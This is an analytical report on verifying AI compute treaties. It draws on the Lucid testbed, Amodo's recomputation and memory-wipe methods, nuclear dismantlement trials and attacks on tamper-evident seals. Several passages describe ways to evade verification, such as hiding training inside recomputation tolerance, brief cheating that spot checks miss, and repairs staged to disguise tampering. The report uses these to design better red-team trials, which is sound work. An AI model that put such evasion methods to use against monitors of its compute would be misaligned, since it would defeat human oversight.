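Lucid sets no limit on false alarms, which a treaty would need, even though live workloads are a good opportunity to count them. A treaty would also need a limit on how much the verifier could learn about the owner's secrets, and Lucid doesn't set one. The red team will look for leaks through side channels, which Lucid expects to measure and limit but not eliminate. Without a figure fixed in advance, it will be hard to decide whether the remaining leak is acceptable.

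Lucid writes that if the architecture stands up to red teaming, it will be ready to become a reference design and be scaled up. Further development therefore seems to depend on the trial, but Lucid does not define "stands up", and a system could meet all four targets even after losing to the red team repeatedly.

### From 16 chips to 100,000

Lucid writes that the project "is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and regards the step from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem. The hardest parts are putting so many devices in the path of the data and making sure that each one is installed correctly. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, each presumably with its own management board and network card. If each server raised one false alarm a year, inspectors would have about 34 to investigate every day.

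The trial is also too small to test some kinds of deception. Disguising tampering as a repair may be one of the best attacks on a large site. But at the rate of interruptions per chip in Meta's training run, Lucid's two servers would have about five interruptions in 18 months, so inspectors would get almost no practice at telling tampering from real repairs unless the red team staged extra breakdowns.

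Small trials are more informative about the individual devices. Cankaya reports growing interest in such trials among the workshop's engineers because off-the-shelf parts can be close to what a treaty would need. But for network taps, programmable network cards are easier to experiment with than custom reprogrammable chips and have worse security properties. Lucid uses a programmable card for the network and a reprogrammable chip for the management board, so a successful attack on the card might exploit a weakness that the eventual product wouldn't have.

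Lucid also acknowledges that no version of the testbed would find chips that their owner never declared.

### Amodo's gradings

Lucid justifies the project partly by citing the Verification SitRep (situation report) from Amodo Design, Tom Milton's company. According to Lucid, the SitRep rates adversarial validation among the least developed parts of the field. The SitRep grades progress on the engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development in a way each could verify. The plan relies on network taps and recomputation.

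*Fides*, an open-source software testbed based on the same plan, gives a fuller list. It counts 17 workstreams: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. The four categories add up to 18, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The table combines the individual grades that Lucid and *Fides* report.

| Amodo's grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for making inference reproducible |
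| Not started | Red teaming of recomputation; new taps and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; network reproducibility |
| Not on track | Security of recomputation servers; verification reporting; tap installation; physical security and audits; detection of hidden signals |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Current work is on algorithms, and the work needed to turn them into a secure installation is mostly late or has not begun. Poor grades support Amodo's case for more government funding, but they also reflect badly on the company, which is working on several of the same problems.

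Lucid wants to move key components from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed" within 18 months. Red teams can test only some of these components in the initial setup, such as reporting and physical security, because it does not recompute anything. Lucid says it will also develop complete recomputation prototypes for red teams to attack in its partners' clusters, but its published targets do not cover these prototypes.

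### Amodo's recomputation pilot

The other obvious target is Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

Recomputation is difficult because language models generate text partly at random. The model scores every possible next word, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. A verifier who knows the starting number, or seed, that produced the noise can repeat the choice. Even then, chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change the word. DiFR therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker would try to hide forbidden work within that tolerance.

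*Fides* includes a reimplementation of DiFR and a few attacks on it. In one test, a substitute model that matched only the most likely word did not escape detection, because the noisy choice also depends on the other words' scores. This is encouraging for the principle, but the test did not attack DiFR's real software, let alone Amodo's rack.

Spot checks are also less likely to catch brief cheating than sustained cheating. In a *Fides* simulation, an operator hid a training step among ordinary inference, and random checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in each reporting period. Over ten periods the chance rose above 99.7%, but an operator who cheated in only one would escape detection slightly more than half the time. A red team should therefore try brief attacks as well as sustained ones, particularly for secrets small enough to steal in one attempt.

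Amodo Design has published more about memory wipes, which are meant to show that a machine is not keeping a hidden model or the results of secret training. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a seed. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows very little time to answer. A machine that had kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers and should not be able to finish before the deadline.

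The security of this method depends on how fast the prover can calculate. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its test processor could perform 40,900 of the necessary operations. Amodo arranged the numbers so that recalculating one takes at least 65,536 operations, so a prover would need to be about 1.6 times as fast as the test processor to have a chance of cheating. Amodo considers one millisecond generous, and a shorter deadline would widen the margin, but a red team should still use the fastest hardware it can find, since a state would.

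Amodo corrected its first results, which had left out part of the security requirement and so gave the wrong wipe times. The corrected estimate, scaled up from tests on H200 hardware, is 43 minutes to wipe the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because they slow down sharply after the first few gigabytes. Operators would be reluctant to lose a day of computing at every wipe and might press for disks to be exempt. But unwiped disks could still hold a model, since a 500-gigabyte model would take up only about 3% of the 15 terabytes of storage that Amodo assumed. Amodo is looking into writing to the disks in parallel, and into data-centre designs that keep storage apart from the computing trays.

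## Nuclear field tests with staged cheating

In 1967 the United States tested a complete arms-control inspection with hosts assigned to cheat. Over four months, American inspectors followed 72 apparent nuclear weapons through dismantling. Forty were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The exercise, Field Test 34 (FT-34), was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* recounts that the Defense Department and the US arms control agency started the project in 1963 to find out whether possible disarmament measures would work.

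The United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. It would obtain the uranium by destroying weapons, and Soviet inspectors would have to watch the destruction. The planners wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real, and how many design secrets they would learn while checking. *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the declassified final report from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives figures for both.

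### Real weapons and graded fakes

The test used four American plants because no single plant did all the work. Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of the other parts. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, had ten days of training and worked in teams of two or four. Planning, running and analysing the test took about 43 person-years, slightly less than the lowest estimate for developing FlexHEG.

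The organisers built four types of fake and graded them by how hard they were to detect. The easiest was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose, because a Geiger counter would show radioactivity in the wrong place. Inspectors would need a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive materials, to detect a fake artillery shell, and X-rays to detect an altered bomb. The organisers expected the last type, a modified training warhead from the Hawk missile, to pass every check.

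Teams inspected the weapons at four levels of access, each adding to the one before. The table's last column shows the number of secrets exposed at all four plants, where access to the other operations also varied.

| Access | What inspectors could use | Fakes recognised | Real weapons accepted | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside view, measurements, weight | 3% | 85% | 34 |
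| 2 | Open access doors, Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 41 |
| 3 | Cameras, neutron counters, gamma spectrometers | 53% | 92% | 60 |
| 4 | X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 112 |

Because the fakes were graded, the organisers could distinguish the instruments' limits from the inspectors' mistakes. With X-rays, a team that made no mistakes would have recognised three of the four types, or 75% of the fakes. The actual teams recognised 62%, so they missed some fakes that X-rays could have revealed.

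Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), a history from the London research group VERTIC, compares this rule to "innocent until proven guilty". Even so, at the lowest level inspectors called 15% of the real weapons fake, and only 48% of all their calls were correct. An inspector who called everything real would have been correct 56% of the time.

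The false alarms would matter even more under a treaty, where fakes would probably be much rarer. If one weapon in 100 were fake and inspectors performed as well as they did with X-rays, they would wrongly accuse the host about eight times for every fake they caught. FT-34 could measure inspectors' error rates because the organisers knew which objects were real and included plenty of both kinds.

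### Cheating in the laboratory

The hosts also cheated on the assays, the laboratory tests of how much uranium or plutonium a sample contained and in what form. Inspectors carried out or watched 504 assay operations, and the hosts falsified 187 of them. Inspectors caught seven, or about 4%.

Some of the tricks were simple. Technicians changed a machine's readout by remote control, or swapped one chemical for another while the inspectors watched. In one test they added iron to the uranium, because iron looks like uranium in the chemical analysis. They then rigged the instrument that should have detected the iron.

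Most of the seven detections came from the hosts' mistakes. The rigged iron detector malfunctioned and reported too little iron to account for the visible sediment in the samples, which made one team suspicious. Another team overheard a technician say that someone had changed part of a machine the night before. The organisers fixed both problems. At the end they brought in three professional laboratory scientists, who caught none of the 12 falsified operations they faced.

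The arms control agency thought a 4% detection rate was still "a substantial risk for the evader". At that rate, a host who cheated 18 times would have about an even chance of getting caught. But the detections came mostly from errors that a practised host would correct, and the agency described the tricks as relatively unsophisticated. The tricks made the uranium look about 2% richer than it was, which would conceal a shortfall of roughly 1,200 kilograms on a transfer of 60,000 kilograms. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

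### What inspectors could have learned

Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, followed the inspectors and listed every classified fact the inspectors could have seen. The totals in the table count some facts more than once because inspectors could learn them in more than one place. With each fact counted once, the total is 33 at the lowest level and 60 at the highest.

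Some leaks came from objects that nobody would think of as secret. Empty shipping containers showed the dimensions of nuclear components. The length of an antenna revealed the frequency of a bomb's radar fuse. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and its analysis revealed another secret.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built facility could cut the 34 exposures of classified information at the lowest level to one. But at that level the inspectors had recognised almost none of the fakes. If inspectors used X-rays, 59 exposures would remain even in the new facility, because the X-ray plates themselves revealed so much.

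After the test, the agency asked a panel of weapons experts to score how valuable the exposed information would be to a foreign country. Adding X-rays raised the average score from 27 to 97, while the share of fakes recognised rose only from 53% to 62%. The experts scored full access to the dismantling at 445. In a paper exercise, laboratory teams with that much information identified every weapon correctly, though some members were only 99% sure that the real ones would explode at full power.

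A government can use these figures to decide how much secrecy to give up for a given gain in detection. An attack on a single device cannot provide them. A red team might show that nobody can forge a Geiger counter's reading, but FT-34's hosts could fool inspectors without touching the counters.

Ordinary errors could also hide cheating. Inspectors compared the weight of the weapons entering the plants with the weight of the parts leaving. The worst discrepancy was 800 pounds, which was only about 3% of the weight of a batch of weapons but equal to about 93% of the weight of its nuclear material. Bad scales and arithmetic mistakes contributed. When a second set of X-rays matched an earlier set, inspectors often didn't fill in the details again. A host who knew this could show a real weapon first and a close copy later.

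### Was it worth doing?

Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission doubted before the test that it would teach them much, and they still thought so afterwards. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo to the commissioners, they called it of "doubtful value". They had already favoured a purpose-built facility. They also noted that the government did not mind whether the weapons were real, provided the Soviet Union handed over the agreed amount of nuclear material.

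That second argument makes the assays more important, but the memo does not mention them, even though inspectors did worst on them. The arms control agency reached the opposite conclusion to the staff's, writing that "all problems cannot be anticipated". It recommended another full field test before any foreign inspection, with the same facilities, procedures and types of weapon that the treaty would involve. This comes close to a readiness gate, although the agency did not set a pass mark.

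The agency's case seems stronger. The commission's staff may have predicted that X-rays would reveal secrets, but they could hardly have predicted a 4% detection rate or an 800-pound weighing error. The test also had clear limits, since the inspectors were not specialists, the organisers scripted the cheating, and both sides were American.

FT-34 had little visible effect on policy. The disarmament deal it was meant to support never came about. Aftergood's *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* calls the test "scarcely a footnote" in nuclear history, despite more than a thousand pages of documentation.

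### Two trials without cheating

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was much more influential, although neither side staged any cheating. It was meant to settle a dispute over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and the two governments agreed to compare their measuring methods on real explosions. Scientists from both countries attended both tests, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the other at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September.

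The United States wanted to measure nuclear tests with CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The older method used seismic waves, which travel more easily through the rock under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. The US government corrected for only about half of the difference that the data suggested. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the government then spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

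In the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140, the planned yield. The US government said that the test had complied, which was reasonable because it had predicted two years earlier that CORRTEX could be wrong by about 30%. But the result shows how easily an honest state can look like a cheat if the parties have not agreed on how to treat measurement error.

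The experiment still achieved its diplomatic purpose, which the White House described on the day of the Nevada test as making agreement on verification easier (Reagan Library, 1988). After the second test, the White House announced in another statement that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries accepted on-site measurement, and the US Senate unanimously approved ratification in September 1990.

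Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute was largely a distraction. Seismic monitoring could have been about as accurate as CORRTEX if the two countries had calibrated it, and CORRTEX could not detect secret tests because someone had to install its cable beforehand. They argue that American officials promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But a former Pentagon official they quote also said that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

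Tom Milton uses the experiment as his model for joint AI trials. It is a good precedent for getting rivals to accept a measuring device. But the hosts had announced both explosions and wanted the measurements to work, so an AI trial run the same way would not show whether the device could detect cheating.

Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear bombs in exercises in December 2008 and June 2009, which Cliff and colleagues observed. The exercises were meant to test whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify another's disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. To avoid leaking secrets, the countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling its "Odin" bombs, and British inspectors played "Luvania". The organisers used a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt instead of weapons material.

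The two countries jointly designed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows inspectors only a green or red light. It then immediately deleted the measurement. The designers used simple, standard parts so that inspectors could ask for a replacement part and examine it for changes. Inspectors used the barrier four times, and it confirmed the cobalt was there each time.

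The exercise exposed several human problems. The hosts were supposed to take every measurement, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all. The hosts also had too few escorts, so they sometimes left inspectors alone with the containers. When inspectors found disturbed seals, imagined camera footage showed that an employee who knew nothing about the exercise had pulled on a door, which was a useful test of an innocent anomaly. But the players only pretended to check that the equipment was genuine, because a real check was too difficult.

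The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, but they were less sure that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. Nobody had tried to deceive them, so the organisers could not test whether the inspectors' confidence was justified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that, in a US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, such confidence could be "easily disrupted".

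Britain and Norway presented their conclusions at the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had shown that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could work on verification together while managing the risk of spreading secrets. They acknowledged that the problem of proving a warhead genuine remained unsolved. The exercises therefore did more to open verification research to non-nuclear states than to change any treaty.

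### From warheads to data centres

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare for it. Both involve well-resourced opponents, sensitive information and equipment with civilian uses. Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

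FT-34's method applies most directly to checking the chips. Inspectors can count the chips, authenticate a sample of them and weigh the servers. A trial could mix real servers with replicas of increasing quality, from empty cases with copied labels to machines with real circuit boards but substitute chips. The results would show which checks each kind of replica could defeat.

Checking what the chips have computed is harder. Inspectors can re-examine a warhead, but a finished training run may leave nothing except a file that the owner can copy elsewhere and delete. The heat has gone, and the chips may already be running customers' work. Inspectors therefore have to rely on evidence recorded during the run. If the owner controlled the power meter or the machines used for recomputation, the inspectors would be in much the same position as FT-34's teams in the host's laboratory.

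Even with a network tap in place, a cheating owner could falsely claim that the disk holding the original data had failed. A trial should include such false claims along with some real disk failures.

The amount of forbidden work can also vary. A weapon in FT-34 was either real or fake, but an owner can hide a small training job inside a large amount of honest inference. An AI trial would have to measure how much forbidden computing escaped detection as well as how many false declarations did, because inspectors could catch 90% of the false declarations and still miss most of the forbidden training.

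Like Lucid's testbed, this kind of trial would not test whether inspectors can find undeclared sites. Baker notes that an earlier system of nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones.

### A trial with false declarations

A comparable AI trial could use a cluster of several hundred chips running real work for three months. Its operators would declare 300 jobs, of which 30 would be false. Only an independent referee would know which jobs were false, and the inspectors would not know how many. These numbers are illustrative.

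As in FT-34, the false jobs should range from easy to nearly impossible to detect:

- a training run that the operators declare as inference without disguising it, which power and network readings should reveal;
- training in short bursts between genuine customer requests;
- inference with a different model from the declared one;
- a job whose records the operators claim to have lost;
- one deception that the designers expect to defeat every check.

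The operators should also be free to invent their own methods and rehearse them on spare machines. FT-34's hosts became harder to catch with practice. To imitate a covert adversary, the sponsor could pay the operators for each hour of forbidden computing they hide, but cancel their earnings for the week if inspectors prove even one declaration false.

Separate inspection teams would work at different levels of access. One would see only the declarations and power readings. Another would also see how much data entered and left, a third could recompute samples, and a fourth could read the full logs and code. The teams would be separate because FT-34's teams worked at several levels and learned as they went, which made it harder to tell whether access or experience had improved their results.

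The referee could measure how much secret information leaks by planting some, such as an unusual model design or an invented customer list. Afterwards each team would list everything it had learned. Experts should also search the evidence themselves, because FT-34's inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified information they were exposed to. A team that found every false job but could also reconstruct the model would have had too much access.

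The cluster should also have faults unrelated to cheating. If hardware failed too rarely, the referee could stage failures and suspicious-looking repairs. Inspectors would have to explain each accusation, and the referee would record whether each correct one came from the monitoring equipment, a careless remark or a guess. In FT-34, this distinction changed the meaning of the 4% detection rate.

Even a perfect result would leave considerable uncertainty. At the 95% confidence level, a team that found all 30 false jobs could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. If it flagged none of the 270 honest jobs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean about 110 false accusations a day in a data centre running 10,000 jobs daily.

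More jobs would narrow these ranges, and here an AI trial has an advantage over a nuclear one. FT-34's organisers had to destroy 40 weapons to get their results, but the AI referee could save the evidence from one cluster and give it to new inspection teams for years, provided the saved data included every sample they might ask to recompute.

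## Laboratory attacks on tamper-evident seals

Arms inspectors cannot watch everything all the time, so they seal containers and equipment before they leave. A seal is a wire loop, a strip of tape or an electronic device that should show at the next visit whether someone has opened the sealed item, though it does not keep anyone out. A tamper-evident enclosure would serve the same purpose for a server full of AI chips, by showing whether someone had opened it.

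Starting in about 1991, the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested seals by attacking them. Roger Johnston led the team there and later at Argonne National Laboratory.

### Results for 244 seals

*New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that by 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and defeated every one. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. *How to do seal VAs* (2006), a set of slides on the same vulnerability assessments, adds that over half the seals were in use for critical applications. Forty-six of them, about 19%, had a role in nuclear safeguards.

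The table gives Johnston's figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for a well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods. Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. Los Alamos had plenty of advanced equipment, but the team had not yet needed it to defeat a seal, even one for nuclear use.

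Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that attacks in an earlier round took four minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to two hours. The later average is lower, perhaps partly because it counts only the fastest attack on each seal.

A state trying to cheat on a treaty would be a far stronger opponent than one person with $78 of tools. In *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, Johnston and Maerli (2003) estimate that a state can command a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. The state also owns the building, and they could think of few other security applications in which the defenders openly install their equipment on the adversary's walls.

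### What counted as a defeat

The team counted a seal as defeated only if the attacker could open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection. Tearing the seal off did not count, because an inspector would notice. The attack had to go undetected under the inspection procedure that the seal's users actually followed. If the team knew of no users, it followed the manufacturer's instructions or, if it had none, a procedure it considered typical.

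The evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is weaker than the headline result suggests. The team developed 393 attacks, and rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors confirmed 7% of them, or about 28. For another 7%, users examined attacked seals more informally and could not find the damage. After seeing a demonstration, users agreed that a further 22% would work, and after a briefing they agreed that another 30% would. No user was available for the remaining 34%, so the team relied on its own judgement.

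Users who accepted a briefing were conceding that their own seals were weak, which gives their opinion some weight, but they could not know how often an inspector would miss the attack. The team wanted more blind tests, but Johnston and Garcia complain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that sponsors rarely paid for them. Johnston's summary also omits the false-alarm rate, which the report on FT-34 includes.

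Johnston and Garcia graded successful attacks on seals by how thorough an inspection they could survive. Attacks in the lowest grade fool an inspector who follows the usual procedure, and those in the next grade fool one who examines the outside of the seal with unusual care. Attacks in a higher grade go undetected even when the inspector opens the seal and looks inside, and those in the highest survive the best available forensic analysis. At the time the team had 289 attacks on 198 seals, and it put about 15% of the attacks in the highest grade because it knew of no technology that could detect them.

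With a good enough examination, inspectors would in principle find the tampering in the other 85% of the attacks, so the result is less hopeless than "every seal failed" sounds. But they would have to examine every seal that carefully, or at least a random sample large enough to deter cheating.

### Why expensive seals did no better

In the 2006 results, the correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, although the researchers had expected costly seals to be harder to defeat. Price accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat time, and each extra dollar was associated with about 0.3 more seconds. The correlation between technical sophistication and defeat time was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

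Johnston blames a flaw that cheap and expensive seals share. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later, and in the meantime the attacker can hide the evidence, erase it or replace the seal with a counterfeit. Better electronics do not help much if the attacker still has that opportunity. The finding applies to the products then available, whose prices may have reflected convenience as much as security, so it does not show that money spent on resisting attack is wasted.

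Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes of "anti-evidence" seals, which store information showing that nobody has tampered with them and erase it instantly if someone does. An attacker would then have to recreate the erased information. Johnston reports better security and low cost, but he was describing his own invention, and his summary includes no attacks on it by anyone else. The tamper-responsive enclosures proposed for AI chips use the same principle when they wipe their keys.

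Johnston found simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Some involved small changes to the seal, but more often they involved changing how people installed and inspected it.

### The inspector's part

Johnston and Garcia write that defeating a seal is "primarily about fooling people", whereas defeating a lock is mostly about beating hardware. They therefore count everything from purchase and storage to inspection, disposal and staff training as part of the seal's security. A seal that shows clear marks of tampering is of little use if the inspector does not know what the marks look like. Johnston wants inspectors to learn the likely attacks on their seals, handle samples of attacked ones, and practise.

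Laboratory tests may also overstate how well inspectors detect tampering. Managers tend to send their best people, who know they are in a test and look harder than usual. Such inspectors miss fewer attacks but may report tampering on more intact seals. A tired inspector checking the two-hundredth server on an ordinary day would probably err toward missing attacks instead.

Attackers can also exploit frequent false alarms. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who set off a bank's alarm every night until the police stop hurrying to the scene. The owner of a data centre could do much the same by causing a long series of disturbances that look innocent.

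### How makers and users responded

Few seal makers seem to have published a response to the results. Johnston and Garcia report that manufacturers and security managers often did not want assessments because they drew attention to problems. Some managers asked anxiously whether a simple countermeasure existed, relaxed when they heard that it did, and never adopted it. *It's in the way that you use it*, an article in the trade magazine DC Velocity, likewise reports that users "almost never" made the recommended changes.

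The most specific dispute concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Johnston and Maerli criticised the agency for adopting seals, such as the metal cup seal and the electronic T-1, that American laboratories had developed for domestic use, where the site's owner is the defender. Staff at US national laboratories replied that the designers had modified both seals first. Johnston's team examined the modified seals and considered the changes "very minor". The staff's reply is known only through their critics' article, so it may have been stronger than it appears there.

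### The IAEA's approval process

The IAEA requires equipment to pass a vulnerability review before inspectors may use it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the process as of 2017. Developers build prototypes and try them in working nuclear facilities. As the design matures, an independent party carries out the review. States fund and develop much of the agency's equipment through national support programmes, and the review must go through a different state's programme from the one developing the device. The equipment goes forward for final authorisation only after a successful review, and general purchase follows authorisation.

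The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) states that an independent entity assesses all authorised sealing systems, and that unattended monitoring systems go through similar assessments.

*Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) lists a positive vulnerability assessment among the requirements for deployment. A negative one can lead to lost time and money, or to "the failure to deploy an instrument or sealing system at all". The IAEA's process is therefore the closest existing example of an assessment that treaty hardware must pass before it is deployed.

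The attacks a device must withstand are less clear. In 2001 the IAEA was drafting a scheme with three levels of assessment, based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The draft specified how to assess equipment but not what security it must provide. *A Review of the IAEA Vulnerability Assessment Level Scheme* (DeVaney, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) counted 243 criteria, of which 77 concerned the development process, 52 concerned keeping the equipment trustworthy after assessment, and only 12 concerned finding vulnerabilities. A developer could have met most of the criteria before anyone tried to break the device.

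Haddal and colleagues do not say who receives a reviewer's findings. Under the Common Criteria procedures that the agency planned to borrow, assessors report problems to the developer in observation reports, then write a technical report to justify their verdict. The agency's 2011 handbook explains how each seal works but not how long it withstood attack. Secrecy about the details is reasonable while thousands of seals are in use, but Johnston and Garcia recommend releasing a summary without the sensitive parts so outsiders can judge how thorough the assessors were. The summary would include the assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, the number of attacks they tried, and the time and cost of each.

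Johnston and Garcia also object to a simple pass, because they believe that every security device has vulnerabilities and that an assessment that finds none "has zero value". This is a good argument against approving a device because its assessors found nothing, but a gate can still require developers to fix what the assessors find and resubmit the device. The IAEA states a similar aim in its handbook, which describes the assessments as ensuring "that weaknesses are mitigated".

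Even so, if independent assessors must approve every IAEA seal, it is surprising that the Los Alamos team could defeat all 46 designs with a role in nuclear safeguards. Some of those were probably American domestic seals that the IAEA never used. Others may have entered service before the agency required such assessments, or the assessors may have approved them despite attacks that they thought inspectors would catch. Johnston's summary does not give results for each seal, so it is unclear which explanations are correct.

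Brockman and colleagues favour bringing assessors in at the design stage, to avoid discovering a basic flaw after years of work. The General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested this in 1998, and the IAEA obtained an improved adhesive seal this way. However, it costs more and delays deployment. An assessor who helped to design a seal may also be reluctant to fail it, so a different team should carry out the final assessment.

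An AI treaty might allow less independence than the IAEA has. The agency supplies equipment that its own contractors have evaluated, and its main worry is that the host will deceive it. DeVaney and colleagues contrast this with American monitoring of a Russian store for material from nuclear weapons. There, Russia would supply, operate and evaluate the monitoring equipment, and the Americans could not touch it after the evaluation. Checks before installation would not be enough, because the Americans would have to keep confirming that the equipment was genuine without handling it. Russian evaluators also aimed to guarantee that they had eliminated all risk, while Western evaluators expected some risk to remain and to have to manage it.

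### Weaknesses in equipment already in use

Approval applies to the version the assessors examined. Haddal and colleagues recommend a new review after any modification and before deployment, because a change can introduce new weaknesses. Johnston and Garcia agree, but found that repeat reviews rarely happened in the seal programmes they knew.

The IAEA has tended to strengthen old seals and replace them gradually. By 1966 the agency was using a metal seal from the US tax service, and Brookhaven National Laboratory then developed soldering techniques to make tampering harder (Richter 2008, *Containment and Surveillance*). Inspectors cut this seal off and take it back to headquarters, where staff compare the scratches and solder inside the cap with earlier pictures. In 2011 the agency was adding laser identification of the metal and an electrical test of the wire. These changes improved the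 inspection, where Johnston had found that most countermeasures belonged.

*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IAEA's metal seal was still in service in 2021, after more than 50 years. The agency had to balance security against cost and ease of use. It planned to expand use of a new seal from 2023, and says this seal will eventually replace all the copper and brass ones. The delay matters because an adversary who finds a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design stays in use, as *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) notes.

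The agency withdrew its first electronic seal, VACOSS, faster. It introduced the seal after 1990 and began taking it out of service in 2006, though VACOSS was still on its list of sealing systems in 2011. The handbook calls the replacement more secure but adds that the manufacturer no longer supported VACOSS, so a security flaw may not have been the main reason for the change. A treaty that relied on AI chip enclosures would need a rule for the years between finding a weakness and replacing the last vulnerable enclosure, such as requiring more frequent inspections of the affected sites.

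### Boxes that people have to open

Seals suit containers that stay shut, but AI servers need frequent repairs. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's training run, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day, or nearly 20,000 a year. As of 2011, the IAEA typically verified about that many metal seals a year worldwide. Many interruptions would not require anyone to open a server, but if one in five did, inspectors at this site would have to handle about 11 openings a day.

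The nuclear industry faces a milder version of this problem. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal* (2017) discusses Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where workers will seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for several decades. Sending an IAEA inspector every time would be a heavy burden, so the paper considers letting the operators apply, check and remove the seals. The IAEA already lets operators attach its newer electronic seal, provided an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

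Data-centre technicians could seal servers themselves after repairs, but a cheating owner would then control them while they are open and easiest to tamper with. Johnston and Maerli point out that no existing seal was designed to reveal whether the person installing it had a hidden agenda. A technician could alter a server and then close it with a genuine seal. Either an inspector or a trustworthy record of the repair would have to cover the whole time the server was open.

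Designers can reduce the number of openings by keeping the parts that need servicing outside the sealed area. The IAEA's newest surveillance camera in 2011 kept its sensitive data and components in a sealed core, so that other people could replace the remaining parts without casting doubt on the pictures. The agency's electronic seal keeps its main batteries, which last two years, in an outer housing. Its inner housing is lined with fine wire to detect drilling, and the seal erases its keys if anyone opens that housing. A server could similarly have its fans and power supplies outside the enclosure. The AI chips and their memory would have to stay inside, however, so the enclosure would still have to be opened to replace them when they fail.

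Petrie and Aarne, whose FlexHEG roadmap includes a project to build such an enclosure, would prefer never to reopen one. They suggest including spare chips so the system can keep running after a few failures. This is easier when the chips communicate through a central switch than when they form a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it need not fit tightly around one model of chip. But it is more likely to contain a broken part. At Meta's rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 14 interruptions a year. An attacker who gets into a large enclosure also reaches more chips at once.

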